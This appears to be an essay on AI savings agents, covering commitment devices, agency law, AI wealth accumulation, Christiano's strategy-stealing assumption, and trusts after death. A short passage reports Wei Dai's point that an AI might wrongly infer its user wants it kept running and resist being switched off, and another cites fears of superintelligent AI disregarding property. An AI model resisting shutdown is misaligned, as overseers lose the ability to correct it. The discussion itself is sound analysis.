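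Competing firms offer such customers contracts that penalise early spending, even when the customers correctly predict their own future patience. In one numerical case with two possible factors, 1 and 0.5, a customer who turns out to be impatient receives remaining payments worth 3.10 instead of 3.57, a loss of 13%. The penalty funds better terms in the patient periods, which the customer values highly when signing. A regulator with the same limited information could not improve on the arrangement, so penalties for early withdrawal are not by themselves evidence of exploitation.

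Chatterjee and Garrett find that customers who overestimate their future patience spend too late. For example, if a customer's discount factor is always 0.4 but they think 0.9 is equally likely, a long contract will suit someone with a factor of about 0.65. Gottlieb and Zhang would call a similar spending path efficient because they judge by long-run preferences, whereas Chatterjee and Garrett judge by the preferences the customer turns out to have. Neither paper uses data. Someone who repeatedly asks to spend more than planned may be giving in to temptation or may have become less patient, and an agent that refuses serves them badly if they have become less patient.

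### Commitment against other people

People also use agents to commit themselves against others, and here patience pays directly. In the model of Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two people divide a sum by taking turns to make offers. Each rejection delays the deal by a round, and each person discounts by their own factor, δ₁ for the one who starts and δ₂ for the other. Let the starter ask for x and the other, when it is their turn, ask for y. Each offers the opponent just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

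x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both bargainers have a discount factor of 0.9, the one who makes the first offer gets about 53%. If that bargainer sends an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the share rises to 92%. The two sides settle in the first round, so the agent has to be willing to wait, but the impatient principal gets the money without waiting.

| Starter's share | Other person bargains alone (0.9) | Other person sends a patient agent (0.99) |
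|---|---|---|
| Starter bargains alone (0.9) | 53% | 9% |
| Starter sends a patient agent (0.99) | 92% | 50% |

When both people delegate, they divide the sum in nearly the same way as before, but the agents' providers can gain. Once the other person has an agent, the person who starts the bargaining gets 9% of the sum without an agent and 50% with one, so a provider without competitors could charge almost 41% of the sum. The other person's provider could charge a similar amount, so the two people together could pay most of the sum in fees.

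The advantage also depends on what the opponent can see. Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) examined contracts between principal and agent that outsiders cannot observe, and found that in simple settings such contracts do not commit the principal to anything. An opponent who cannot see the agent's instructions will suspect that the principal has privately told it to settle. Publishing the instructions is not enough if the principal can later change them in private. Mathias Dewatripont's *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) showed that a contract with a third party can still commit someone when the parties can renegotiate, provided that one of them has private information that hinders a new deal. If both know everything, they will abandon any contract that no longer serves them.

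An AI agent's instructions could in principle be easier to observe than a human agent's, since the provider could let the other side inspect them. Secret renegotiation is harder to rule out, because the principal can send the agent a private message, or shut it down and bargain in person. When a person uses an agent to bind their later self, observation is not a problem, because the later self can read the contract. Renegotiation is a greater risk, however, because the person tempted to change the contract is the one who signed it.

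### Central banks as delegated patience

Governments have already tried delegation on a large scale. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once firms and workers have set wages on that expectation, it can raise employment with a little extra inflation. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets inflation and no extra jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

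In a simplified version of the model, the government wants employment k points above its normal level and gives employment a weight λ relative to inflation. Inflation then averages λk in equilibrium, or 2% a year if k is 4 and λ is 0.5. A banker with a λ of 0.1 would reduce inflation to 0.4%, but would offset only an eleventh of any sudden fall in employment, compared with a third under the government. Rogoff concluded that the best banker is stricter than society but not infinitely strict. Amador and colleagues found the same conflict between commitment and flexibility in personal saving. The banker differs from society in the weight placed on inflation, not in the discount factor, but a higher value of either makes an agent resist a temptation that its principal would give in to.

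Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegating monetary policy under a contract that fines the central banker for inflation moves the problem without solving it. The government has to enforce the contract, and it has the same reason not to enforce it as it had to inflate in the first place. Henrik Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, modelled a government that can undo the delegation at a cost, and found that delegation helps only to the extent that undoing it is costly. The 2.9% exit penalty likewise makes it costly for one person to undo a commitment.

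Despite this objection, delegation can help if it is hard to revoke quickly. Changing a central bank's mandate usually takes legislation, public debate and time, and the government's temptation may pass before the change is made. A person can dismiss a savings agent alone and immediately, with one message, so an employee who wants similar protection has to create obstacles deliberately. Whoever can remove those obstacles must not share the employee's temptation.

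### Revocation at will

The law does little to make such commitments binding. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. A principal who breaks that promise may owe damages, but the agent must stop acting once it has notice of the revocation. The *Restatement*'s commentary also treats a computer program as a tool, not a legal agent, so any such duties fall on the provider.

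The exceptions to a principal's right to revoke an agent's authority are narrow. A lender may hold a power to sell the borrower's pledged property, and the borrower cannot cancel that power before repaying. Someone who has agreed to buy shares may hold an irrevocable right to vote them. In both cases the power protects the interest of someone other than the principal. The employee's planning self does not qualify, because the law treats it and the payday self as one person. A charge for leaving may not be enforceable either. Common-law courts are reluctant to enforce contract terms that punish a party out of proportion to the other side's loss, and a provider that loses a yearly fee of 0.5% when a customer leaves may struggle to justify a charge of 5.7%.

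The rule is useful because it lets people escape a provider that raises its fees, an agent that follows its own goals, or an instruction that has become foolish. But it also destroys the commitment they hired the agent to provide.

Suppose an irrevocable agent might go wrong and lose 40% of a person's money, while someone free to dismiss the agent would do so in time. By a rough calculation, the planning self should accept the irrevocable agent only if the chance of this loss is below about 19% when β is 0.5, or about 5% when β is 0.7. Few people could be confident that a new AI system, left in charge for decades, carries less risk than that. Someone with mild present bias should therefore probably keep the right to revoke, and even a strongly biased person needs good evidence about the agent before giving up that right.

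### Designs in between

A notice period gives up much less flexibility than an irrevocable contract. If dismissal takes effect one period after the person asks for it, the agent works like Laibson's asset, which also requires one period's notice, and the person keeps to the advance plan without any penalty. The delay has to last at least as long as the temptation, so a day may be enough to stop an impulsive purchase, while someone who overspends every payday may need a month or more.

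Requiring notice makes a person with a broken boiler wait for the money, and it leaves a bad provider in control of the balance for one more period. A contract can avoid the second problem by separating the right to dismiss the agent from the right to spend the money. The person could then replace the provider at once, while a separate custodian held the balance and released it only under the original plan. Many pension systems already let savers move a fund between firms without cashing it in. The custodian must also enforce the original terms, because otherwise new providers could attract tempted customers by offering looser ones.

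Requiring a third party's consent works better in a case like the boiler, because a spouse or friend can look at it and can often tell an emergency from a whim more reliably than software can. But the tempted person would give up as much as 5.7% of their wealth to be let off, so the third party must be unwilling to accept payment and willing to refuse someone they care about. The arrangement also gives one person power over another's money, which a controlling partner could abuse.

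Using both together limits that danger. Any withdrawal beyond the plan would require one period's notice, which the third party could shorten but not lengthen. A person with a real emergency would get the money quickly, or one period later if the third party unfairly refused. An override log of the kind Schrage proposes could record how often the third party agreed, which would help the person see whether shortening the wait had become a habit.

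Requiring notice or consent doesn't work if a lender will advance the money in the meantime. The agent would need some control over new borrowing, such as a freeze on the person's credit file that takes as long to lift as the money takes to release.

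## Theory: saving as fast as a patient AI system

If one of these designs works and an agent keeps a person to the saving plan they made in a calm moment, the person in the three-period example gets the full gain of 9.1%, less the fee. Their wealth may still fall behind that of an AI system that never spends its own assets, because the person's plan includes spending.

### How a small gap compounds

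Let AI systems hold 1% of all wealth and humans the other 99%, and let everyone earn 5% a year. The AI systems reinvest the whole return. The humans reinvest 3 points of it and spend 2. After t years the AI systems' share is

1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 99 × 1.03ᵗ).

That comes to about 6% after 100 years, half after about 239, and 76% after 300. The table gives the result for other spending rates.

| Points of the 5% return that humans spend | AI share after 100 years | AI share after 300 years | Growth of human wealth in 100 years |
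|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 132-fold |
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 51-fold |
| 2 | 6% | 76% | 19-fold |
| 5 | 57% | over 99.9% | none |

If the humans' agents reinvest everything, the shares stay fixed forever, but the humans consume none of the return. That is bearable while people can live on wages. Without wages, they would consume nothing for a century while their wealth grew to 132 times its initial level.

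The humans who spend 2 points still see their wealth grow 19-fold in a century, and their spending grows with it. Only their share of total wealth falls, which matters most for things in limited supply, such as land or political influence.

A higher return makes humans lose their majority sooner only if they spend more when they earn more. At a return of 30%, they would keep it for about 296 years if they still spent 2 percentage points of the return, but for about 47 years if they still spent two fifths of the return.

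The example favors the AI systems by assuming that they pay no tax and spend nothing on themselves, although electricity and hardware count as spending unless they earn a return. A provider's fee, however, reduces the humans' share as much as spending the same amount would. Small disadvantages like these take a long time to matter. *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares them to the slightly too high costs of a firm that will probably survive the next year but may not survive several decades.

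### The strategy-stealing assumption

The general form of the reply, that humans can use AI to do whatever a rival AI would do, comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He considers a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The assumption is that whatever such a system could do to shape the long-run future, an equally large group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can decide how to use later. He thinks the flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Game theorists use "strategy-stealing" for arguments in which one player adopts a strategy that was open to the other.

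If the assumption holds, the humans could divide into 99 groups that each hold as much as the AI and do as well as it does, so they should expect to keep 99% of the influence. Christiano thinks the assumption applies best to gathering resources, because an AI working for a human can follow the same investment plan as its rival and put the money into the human's account.

He doesn't think it is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may not be able to build capable AI that does what they want. The last concerns saving. People care about many things besides the distant future, so if the AI devoted all its resources to the future and humans devoted only a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a "one-time advantage" and suggests that the majority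 might win it back, for example by taxing savers.

In the table, however, the AI systems' advantage grows every year. The difference is how humans divide their money. Suppose they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything, and go on spending 2 points a year from the other nine tenths. The AI share then reaches 4% after 100 years and about 9% after 300, where it almost stops rising. Humans spend a tenth less each year than they would have without the fund, a modest sacrifice for keeping their share of all wealth from falling to a quarter. But after 300 years the fund holds 97% of human wealth, and no human may ever spend it.

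The fund works only if people leave it alone. In a comment under Christiano's post, Wei Dai noted that the advantage might not be "one-time" if human values change inconsistently over time, though he did not pursue the point. With present bias, for example, people may take a little from the fund each year while intending to leave it untouched from the next year onwards. A commitment device that protected the fund would turn a loss that recurs every year into one that happens once, but it would have to bind heirs as well as founders.

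### An agent that respects its user's mistakes

Dai also objected more broadly that Christiano was too quick to set aside the weight people give to the long term. If people would, on reflection, want to care more about the distant future, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what that future might hold. People also make many other mistakes. Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes, because its user must be able to correct it, will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and plans far ahead to achieve them. The gap matters most if there are AI systems with other goals that can exploit human errors. He saw a basic conflict between respecting a user's short-term preferences and staying competitive in the long run.

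Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not a hasty order to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier work seemed to describe much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the meaning of the phrase was shifting between narrow wishes, which made the AI seem safe, and broad ones, which made it seem competitive.

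Christiano then said that he meant preferences on reflection, which are roughly what the person would prefer after thinking it through and may differ from what they say when asked. He argued that his proposal makes no sense otherwise, because a user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control of a situation. An AI that keeps them in control must therefore understand control better than they do at the time. Abram Demski wondered whether an AI serving short-term preferences would hand out candy, since people like the taste and refuse it only because of the later consequences. Christiano answered that people's preferences about what happens soon depend partly on what it leads to.

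An agent that follows the employee's preferences on reflection can refuse a payday request for money that the employee would regret, much as the planning self would want, but it has to guess what those preferences are. Dai pointed out that an AI might wrongly conclude that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and then resist being switched off. Christiano replied that people's preferences on reflection normally include being able to correct the AI, and that designers may want to guarantee this ability anyway, to protect against error. A savings agent built that way would let the employee dismiss it on payday, so the employee would need a notice period or some other obstacle to keep to the plan.

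Someone might also think carefully about how much of their wealth to enjoy and still decide to spend 2 points a year. An agent that follows their preferences on reflection then has to pay the money out, and the AI systems' share rises as in the table. So if people really do care less about the distant future than their rivals do, Christiano's answer does not remove Dai's worry that humans will fall behind.

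### Equal advisers and unequal savers

Trammell's December 2025 essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar result for humans alone. Once machines can do all work, they argue, inequality would level off only if everyone paid the same tax rate, had no sudden gains or losses of wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, they suggest, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

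If some people go on saving more than others, inequality never levels off. Trammell and Patel stress that this holds "for whatever reason" people save more, and even if the best AI advisers make all the investment decisions. An adviser can get every client the same return, but clients earn it only on what they leave invested. If one client reinvests 5 points of that return and another reinvests 3, the wealth gap between them keeps growing, as it did between the AI systems and the humans in the table.

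The same applies to clients who prefer safety. Investors who follow something like the Kelly rule, which maximises the average growth rate of wealth over the long run, come to own nearly all the wealth. If an asset earns 4 percentage points a year more than a safe one, with yearly swings of about 20%, the wealth of a client who puts everything into it grows about half a point a year faster, on average, than that of a client who puts in half. The cautious client may be content with this, and a faithful agent would not push them to take more risk.

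Self-control would matter more in such an economy than it does now. People who overspend today can rebuild their savings from wages. Trammell and Patel argue that when almost all income comes from capital, neither people who overspend nor their heirs could ever recover. A commitment device would therefore be more valuable to anyone with savings.

The argument requires machines to replace labour almost completely, capital to keep earning a good return however much of it there is, and courts to go on protecting property. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts the second condition. For capital to outgrow wages without limit, he argues, its return must always cover wear, obsolescence and the 3–5% a year that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress in AI makes this harder by making machines obsolete sooner. He thinks capital's share of income could instead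 rise to 60% or 70% and stop there, leaving workers a substantial income.

This objection is more reassuring about human wages than about human ownership. Albrecht assumes that all savers want the same return. If AI systems held wealth and would accept a 1% return, they would keep accumulating after human savers had stopped, and could push the return below what humans require to keep their savings invested. Humans would then start to spend their capital. But while wages remain substantial, people could live on them and let their agents reinvest the whole return, which is the only case in the table where their share holds steady.

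The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises. He says the unstated ones include that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when AI systems far outthink them, and that governments respect property without limit. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, the best returns will go to the ones told to pursue them. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a human property claim against a superintelligent machine to writing "I own you" on an index card and waving it at the sea. A strong enough AI system would not need to out-save anyone, and a savings agent would not protect people from it.

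Another criticism applies even if property rights hold. A reader replied under the essay that new kinds of capital appear quickly during technological upheavals, and that AI systems would know about them before humans did, so people could not simply buy a share of everything. If so, delegation would not even make humans and AI systems equally skilled investors. If the humans' agents earned 4% while the AI systems earned 5%, the AI share would reach 15% after 300 years, even if the humans spent nothing.

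The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz discusses, also questions whether shares of wealth matter, arguing that people should care about inequality in consumption rather than wealth. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, but he grants that people have good reason to fear wealth that turns into power.

Trammell and Patel prefer new rules to trying to change the savers themselves. They suggest heavy taxes on capital and extending to individuals the rule that American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Mowshowitz expects a spending requirement to cause enormous waste. A tax would avoid that, since someone else would receive the money. In the example, a yearly tax of 1.9% on AI-held wealth would keep its share at 1% while humans went on spending 2 points. The tax would require a government that could find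 the assets and collect the money.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

There is some evidence that patient people end up richer. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen as children to an online experiment, and 3,620 completed it. Participants received ten blocks of points, to be paid out as real money in eight weeks, and could delay any of them by another eight weeks in return for interest of between 5% and 25%. The researchers measured patience as the average share of blocks a person delayed over five such choices, then linked each person's choices to official records of their income, debts and assets.

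The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution of their age group than the least patient third in every year from 2001 to 2015. People with the highest patience score ranked 11.4 percentiles above those with the lowest. This difference fell to 8.5 percentiles with 70 controls, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitude to risk. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did and half as well as parents' wealth, but patience alone explained only about 1% of the variation in people's wealth ranks.

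These results concern the kind of patience that delegation does not change. Both payment dates were in the future, so present bias should not have affected the main measure. When Epper and colleagues compared these choices with choices about money paid the same day, they found no present bias on average, and the people who did show it were not significantly poorer. They caution that choices about money may be a poor way to detect present bias, so the study gives little reason to think that self-control is unimportant. It does suggest that lasting differences in patience accompany lasting differences in wealth.

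Nobody can assign patience to people at random, so the study cannot prove that patience caused the wealth. Rich people might find it easier to wait. But the researchers found a similar pattern among 2,548 older Danes who had answered a cruder question about patience when they were between 18 and 21, about thirty years before the wealth data begin. Patience made no detectable difference to wealth among people with less than a month's income in cash and similar assets, probably because they could not borrow more and so could not fall further behind.

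The study cannot show how an AI system's wealth would grow. It compares people who all earn wages, spend on themselves and expect to retire, and it covers fifteen years rather than three hundred. The scores rank people by patience but do not measure how fast they would spend down a fortune. Taken literally, the choices imply discounting the future by 39% to 51% a year, and people who applied those rates to their savings would have none. An AI system that never spent would lie far outside the range of the data. The experiment also did not test whether a savings agent would raise the least patient Danes to the position of the most patient.

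### What delegation can equalise

The β–δ model can separate the two causes of falling behind. Let a person with logarithmic enjoyment live off their wealth for an unlimited number of years, with a return of 5%. Each year, the current self gives this year's spending a weight of 1 and all later years together a weight of βδ/(1 − δ). The person therefore spends a share

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + βδ)

of their wealth at the start of each year. With δ at about 0.981 and no present bias, this is 1.9%, and what remains grows by 3% a year, as in the first example. The next table shows what present bias adds, and what happens if an agent removes it. The AI systems again start with 1% of all wealth.

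| | Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth | AI share after 100 years | AI share after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, β = 0.5 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 31% | 99.9% |
| No agent, β = 0.7 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 13% | 97% |
| Agent holds to the advance plan | 1.9% | 3.0% | 6% | 76% |
| Agent reinvests everything | 0 | 5.0% | 1% | 1% |

With β at 0.5, an agent that corrects for present bias nearly triples the growth of the person's wealth and doubles the time before the AI systems own half of all wealth, from about 121 years to 239. The same holds for people who know little about investing, provided that their agent earns the same return as anyone else's.

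To close the rest of the gap, the agent would have to override δ, and it would no longer be acting for anyone. An agent that refuses a payday request can claim to serve the self who made the plan. Here the planning self also wants to spend 1.9% a year, as does every later self when looking ahead. An agent that reinvested everything would be growing the fund for its own sake, against the principal's wishes at every date, and no one would enjoy the gain from patience.

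People's other values, as well as a settled wish to consume, may slow their accumulation of wealth. In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may be at a disadvantage against "locust-like" values, which favor growth and power for their own sake, even if engineers learn to make AI do what its users want. An agent that faithfully acts on its principal's values would have the same disadvantage. People who want both to spend and to keep their share of wealth would need something more than a faithful agent, such as a tax on AI-held wealth or a fund that neither they nor their heirs can open.

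## Theory and law: agents that outlast their principals

A fund that neither its founder nor the heirs can open will eventually run on a dead person's instructions. The calculations so far have also ignored death by assuming that the person who spends 1.9% of their wealth each year lives forever. Real savers may die before they can spend their money, which gives them a reason to spend sooner even without present bias. An AI agent won't account for this unless its goal includes it.

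### Mortality and the discount rate

Economists often describe patience with a yearly discount rate, ρ, instead of a discount factor. A rate of 2% corresponds to a factor of about 0.98. Menahem Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, worked out how an uncertain lifespan adds to that rate. Olivier Blanchard (1985), in *Debt, Deficits, and Finite Horizons*, used a simple version in which the risk of death, μ, is the same every year. The chance of being alive after t years is then e^(−μt). A person without heirs gains nothing from money they do not live to spend, so they weight enjoyment t years ahead by

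e^(−ρt) × e^(−μt) = e^(−(ρ + μ)t).

They discount at ρ + μ. If the mortality rate μ is 2% a year, the chance of living another 50 years is e^(−1), or about 37%, so mortality alone cuts the weight of a pleasure 50 years away by 63%.

If the person from the previous section, who has logarithmic enjoyment, a return of 5% and a δ of about 0.981, also faces this 2% risk of death, their best plan is to spend about 3.8% of their wealth each year. An agent that knows their δ but ignores death pays out 1.9%. Its payments start at half the level the person wants and take about 35 years to catch up, by which time the person has an even chance of being dead. The person would give up about 18% of their wealth in advance to have their best plan instead.

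That loss is large compared with the harm the agent is supposed to prevent. Someone with a β of 0.7 who manages alone loses about 7% of their wealth relative to the same plan, so they are better off with no agent than with one that ignores death. With a β of 0.5, the loss from managing alone is about 25%, so even an agent that ignores death is an improvement.

The risk of death is small at thirty and large at eighty, so an agent that ignores it might serve a young customer well for decades and then hold back money when the customer has the least time left to use it.

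### An agent told only to make the account grow

Suppose the employee gives the agent the simpler instruction to make the account as valuable as possible. Each year the agent can pay out $1,000 or keep it, and if it keeps the money, the account holds $1,050 more a year later. Paying out never raises the balance, so the agent never does it. At 5%, an account of $100,000 grows to $1.1 million after 50 years and $13 million after 100, and its owner spends none of it. The agent is doing exactly what the employee asked, so this can happen without any hidden goals.

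One fix is to give the agent an end date. If it must hand over everything after 30 years, it pays out $432,000, but the person has a 45% chance of dying first. A person who survives receives the whole sum at once, with no further protection from their present bias.

A payout rule, which fixes when and how much of the fund the agent must pay, spreads the money out over time. An agent that pays 5% of the balance each year costs the person only about 4% of their wealth compared with their own best plan, and anyone can check from a bank statement whether it has followed the rule. But the rule doesn't adjust for a broken boiler or a terminal diagnosis. It also limits a fund's growth only when returns are modest. Trammell points out that the 5% minimum payout for American foundations would do little to limit their growth if full automation pushed interest rates far above 5%. With a return of 30%,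 a fund that paid out 5% would still grow by more than 23% a year.

The agent could instead discount at the principal's own rate, ρ + μ, and raise its payments as the principal ages. This is the best rule if the agent has the right numbers, but nobody can observe ρ directly, and a good estimate of μ requires access to the principal's health records. If the agent estimates μ at 1% when it is actually 2%, the principal loses about 4% of their wealth, as much as under the plain 5% rule. A provider that charges a percentage of the balance also earns more when its estimate of μ is too low, and the customer would struggle to prove the error.

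| Rule for a fund of $100,000 | Paid out in the first year | Left after 35 years | Cost to a person without heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount at the person's own rate | $3,800 | $140,000 | none |
| Pay 5% of the balance each year | $5,000 | $92,000 | 4% of wealth |
| Use the person's δ but ignore death | $1,900 | $281,000 | 18% of wealth |
| Pay everything after 30 years | nothing | nothing | depends on other income |
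| Maximise the balance | nothing | $552,000 | the whole fund |

Even the best of these rules leaves $140,000 unspent if the person dies after 35 years. A life annuity avoids this by giving the buyer an income until death in exchange for their savings. The seller uses the money left by buyers who die to pay those still alive. Yaari showed that a person without heirs should put all their savings into annuities if the price is fair. In this example, that would be worth as much to them as 65% more wealth. Real annuities cost more than the fair price, and buyers usually cannot cancel them, so the person would need to be confident that the seller will stay in business.

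### Who gets what is left

Trammell cites an estimate that about half of the money people leave to their heirs is left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. A person with a patient agent would probably have more left over. The gain from patience then goes to whoever holds the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after all fixed payments. A will can give that claim to relatives or a charity. Without a will, inheritance law determines which relatives receive the money, and if there are none it usually goes to the state.

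*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, notes that AI systems cannot own property, so the AI agent cannot hold the claim itself. But its provider can profit without a claim on the fund by charging a yearly fee for as long as the account stays open. A 0.5% fee on the $552,000 in the table is about $2,800 a year.

The provider may also end up in control. The same paper describes how the firms that train a model, host it and build products on it all shape an agent's behavior alongside the user. Christina Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep a lasting but incomplete influence over agents that supposedly act for their users. These firms continue to instruct the agent after the user has died and can no longer do so.

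It is also possible that nobody takes charge. An executor may not know which services hold a dead person's assets, Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026) warn in *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards. The assets then have no manager and, in effect, no owner. A fund in this position could grow for decades without benefiting anyone except the provider.

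### Agency ends at death, but a trust continues

According to Keystone Law's *Does Power of Attorney End at Death*, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies, and the executor or administrator of the estate takes control of the assets. Under the American *Restatement* of agency law, the agent's authority ends only when it has notice of the death. A human agent usually hears of the death, but an AI agent that pays its own subscription from the principal's account may not. Flanagan and colleagues found no standard way for online services to learn that a customer has died. Until someone tells the provider, the agent can keep investing, perhaps lawfully.

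A trust does not need a living principal. The person who sets it up, called the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's written terms. An employee who wants the saving plan to continue after their death could therefore set up a trust and have the trustee use the AI agent.

Trusts can also be too patient. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes in detail the best-known case, the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker who died in 1797. He left about £600,000 in trust and ordered the trustees to reinvest all the income in land until all nine of his sons, grandsons and their children who were alive or already conceived at his death had died. The estate would then go in three equal parts to the eldest male-line descendant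 of each son or, if there were none, to the Crown to help pay the national debt. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive any of the fund.

His family went to court. Calculations at the time suggested that at 5% interest the fund could pass £19 million in seventy years. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, thought the will unkind but lawful and upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. Scottish judges, by contrast, had struck down a landowner's settlements in 1752 because his descendants might own a great estate while his heirs starved in the meantime.

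Loughborough then took the matter to Parliament, which passed the Accumulations Act 1800. Later settlors could order trustees to accumulate income only for one of four periods:

- the settlor's own life
- 21 years after the settlor's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived when the settlor died
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult

The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust ran until 1856. At 5% it would have reached about £10.7 million by then, but in 1859 it held little more than £500,000. Sixty years of litigation had produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Trustees of the period also tended to hold safe, low-yielding assets (Sitkoff 2005, *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*), and trusts under court supervision paid extra fees and commissions. Neither Thellusson nor his descendants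 got most of the gain from his patience.

Sitkoff concludes that the fear of such trusts was misplaced, because a trust can gather an outsized share of wealth only if its investments beat all others, which is nearly impossible. But a trust can also gain share by spending less than other investors. In the previous section's example, the AI systems' wealth grew faster than humans' on the same return because they spent nothing. Thellusson's fund stayed small because costs and poor investments consumed its return. An AI agent could remove much of that cost, so the fund's failure is weak evidence that a modern fund with the same instructions would stay small.

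### Looser limits

American courts also restricted trusts through the rule against perpetuities, which in its traditional form requires that everyone's right to the property become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. In 1941 a federal appeals court held that trustees could accumulate income for the same period.

Many states have since abandoned the limit or greatly extended it. By 2005, Sitkoff reports, twenty had abolished it for trusts. They did so because a 1986 federal tax reform let a settlor place a limited sum in a trust and keep it free of inheritance taxes for as long as state law let the trust last. By 2003, about $100 billion, roughly a tenth of all reported trust assets, had moved to states without the limit. The Minnesota Legislature replaced a 90-year period with one of 500 years for trusts created from August 2025. According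 to Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, over thirty other states had already lengthened their periods, and South Dakota had abolished the rule altogether. In England and Wales, trusts created since April 2010 may accumulate income for their whole life, as HMRC's *Legal background to trusts & estates* explains, but the law normally limits that life to 125 years.

The old restriction on accumulation can still invalidate a carelessly drafted trust provision. In 1999 Maine's highest court struck down a clause that told trustees to reinvest a quarter of a trust's income every year, because the clause had no time limit. An instruction to make an account grow, with no end date, has the same defect. Professionally drafted perpetual trusts usually permit but do not require the trustee to accumulate income. A beneficiary who needs money can then press the trustee for it, and a court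 can step in if the trustee abuses this discretion. If the trustee used an AI agent that followed a fixed rule, the beneficiaries would need the same right to challenge the rule.

### Agents after their users' deaths

Recent proposals deal mostly with how an agent's authority should pass to someone else. Flanagan and colleagues suggest a digital estate service that records whom a person has chosen to manage their accounts. The service would give that manager access only after confirming the person's death or incapacity. The manager could then carry out instructions such as deleting a blog five years later. An OpenID Foundation group is drafting a standard for delegated authority that covers AI agents, but the draft does not deal specifically with death.

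A death can be hard to confirm. Flanagan and colleagues note that people fake deaths, families fail to report them, and authorities sometimes have to withdraw a death notice. After a first report, a savings agent could sensibly stop new investments and keep the money where it is, since it could reverse both steps. It should pay the heirs only after the death is confirmed.

*A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, an undated proposal published online, goes further and builds a will into the agent. The owner names an executor and beneficiaries, decides which bills and automated tasks continue and for how long, and chooses whether the agent is eventually archived, "distilled" or deleted. These settings would determine what the agent does after the owner dies, but perhaps not who owns the money. Many legal systems recognise a will only if the person signed it before witnesses, so an executor could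 be legally required to ignore the agent's settings for the owner's savings. It is safer to put the end date and the beneficiaries in an ordinary will or trust and have the agent follow it.

### When the principal wants the longer horizon

The 18% loss assumed a person who cares about nothing that happens after their death. Many people do care. Let a be the weight a person gives to their heirs' enjoyment relative to their own. The weight on enjoyment t years ahead becomes

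e^(−ρt) × [e^(−μt) + a(1 − e^(−μt))].

If a is 1, the bracket equals 1 and mortality drops out, so the agent that ignores death is right. If a is 0.5, mortality lowers the weight on enjoyment fifty years ahead by about 32%, compared with 63% for someone without heirs. An agent therefore needs to know both how long its principal is likely to live and how much the principal cares about descendants or causes.

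It is unclear how many people want a very long horizon. Trammell believes that people on average care less about money for their heirs than about their own future spending. *Perpetuities or Taxes* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) found that states that abolished the rule against perpetuities before the tax reform attracted no extra trust business. Settlors apparently did not value perpetual control enough to move their money for that alone. But the later rush into perpetual trusts to save tax does not prove that settlors were indifferent to the future, because saving tax for one's descendants is also a way of caring about them.

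Even a devoted ancestor knows little about distant heirs. Sitkoff quotes the Victorian lawyer Arthur Hobhouse, who thought people could provide wisely for those they "know and see", but that beyond this circle events constantly defeat even the best judgment. The traditional perpetuities period follows a similar idea. An agent could adopt it by managing the fund until 21 years after the death of the last family member its principal had known, then handing it over. The Scottish Law Commission suggested a more flexible approach, letting a court change a long-lasting trust if circumstances had changed materially. Either approach would leave control of the fund with living people who can respond to events.

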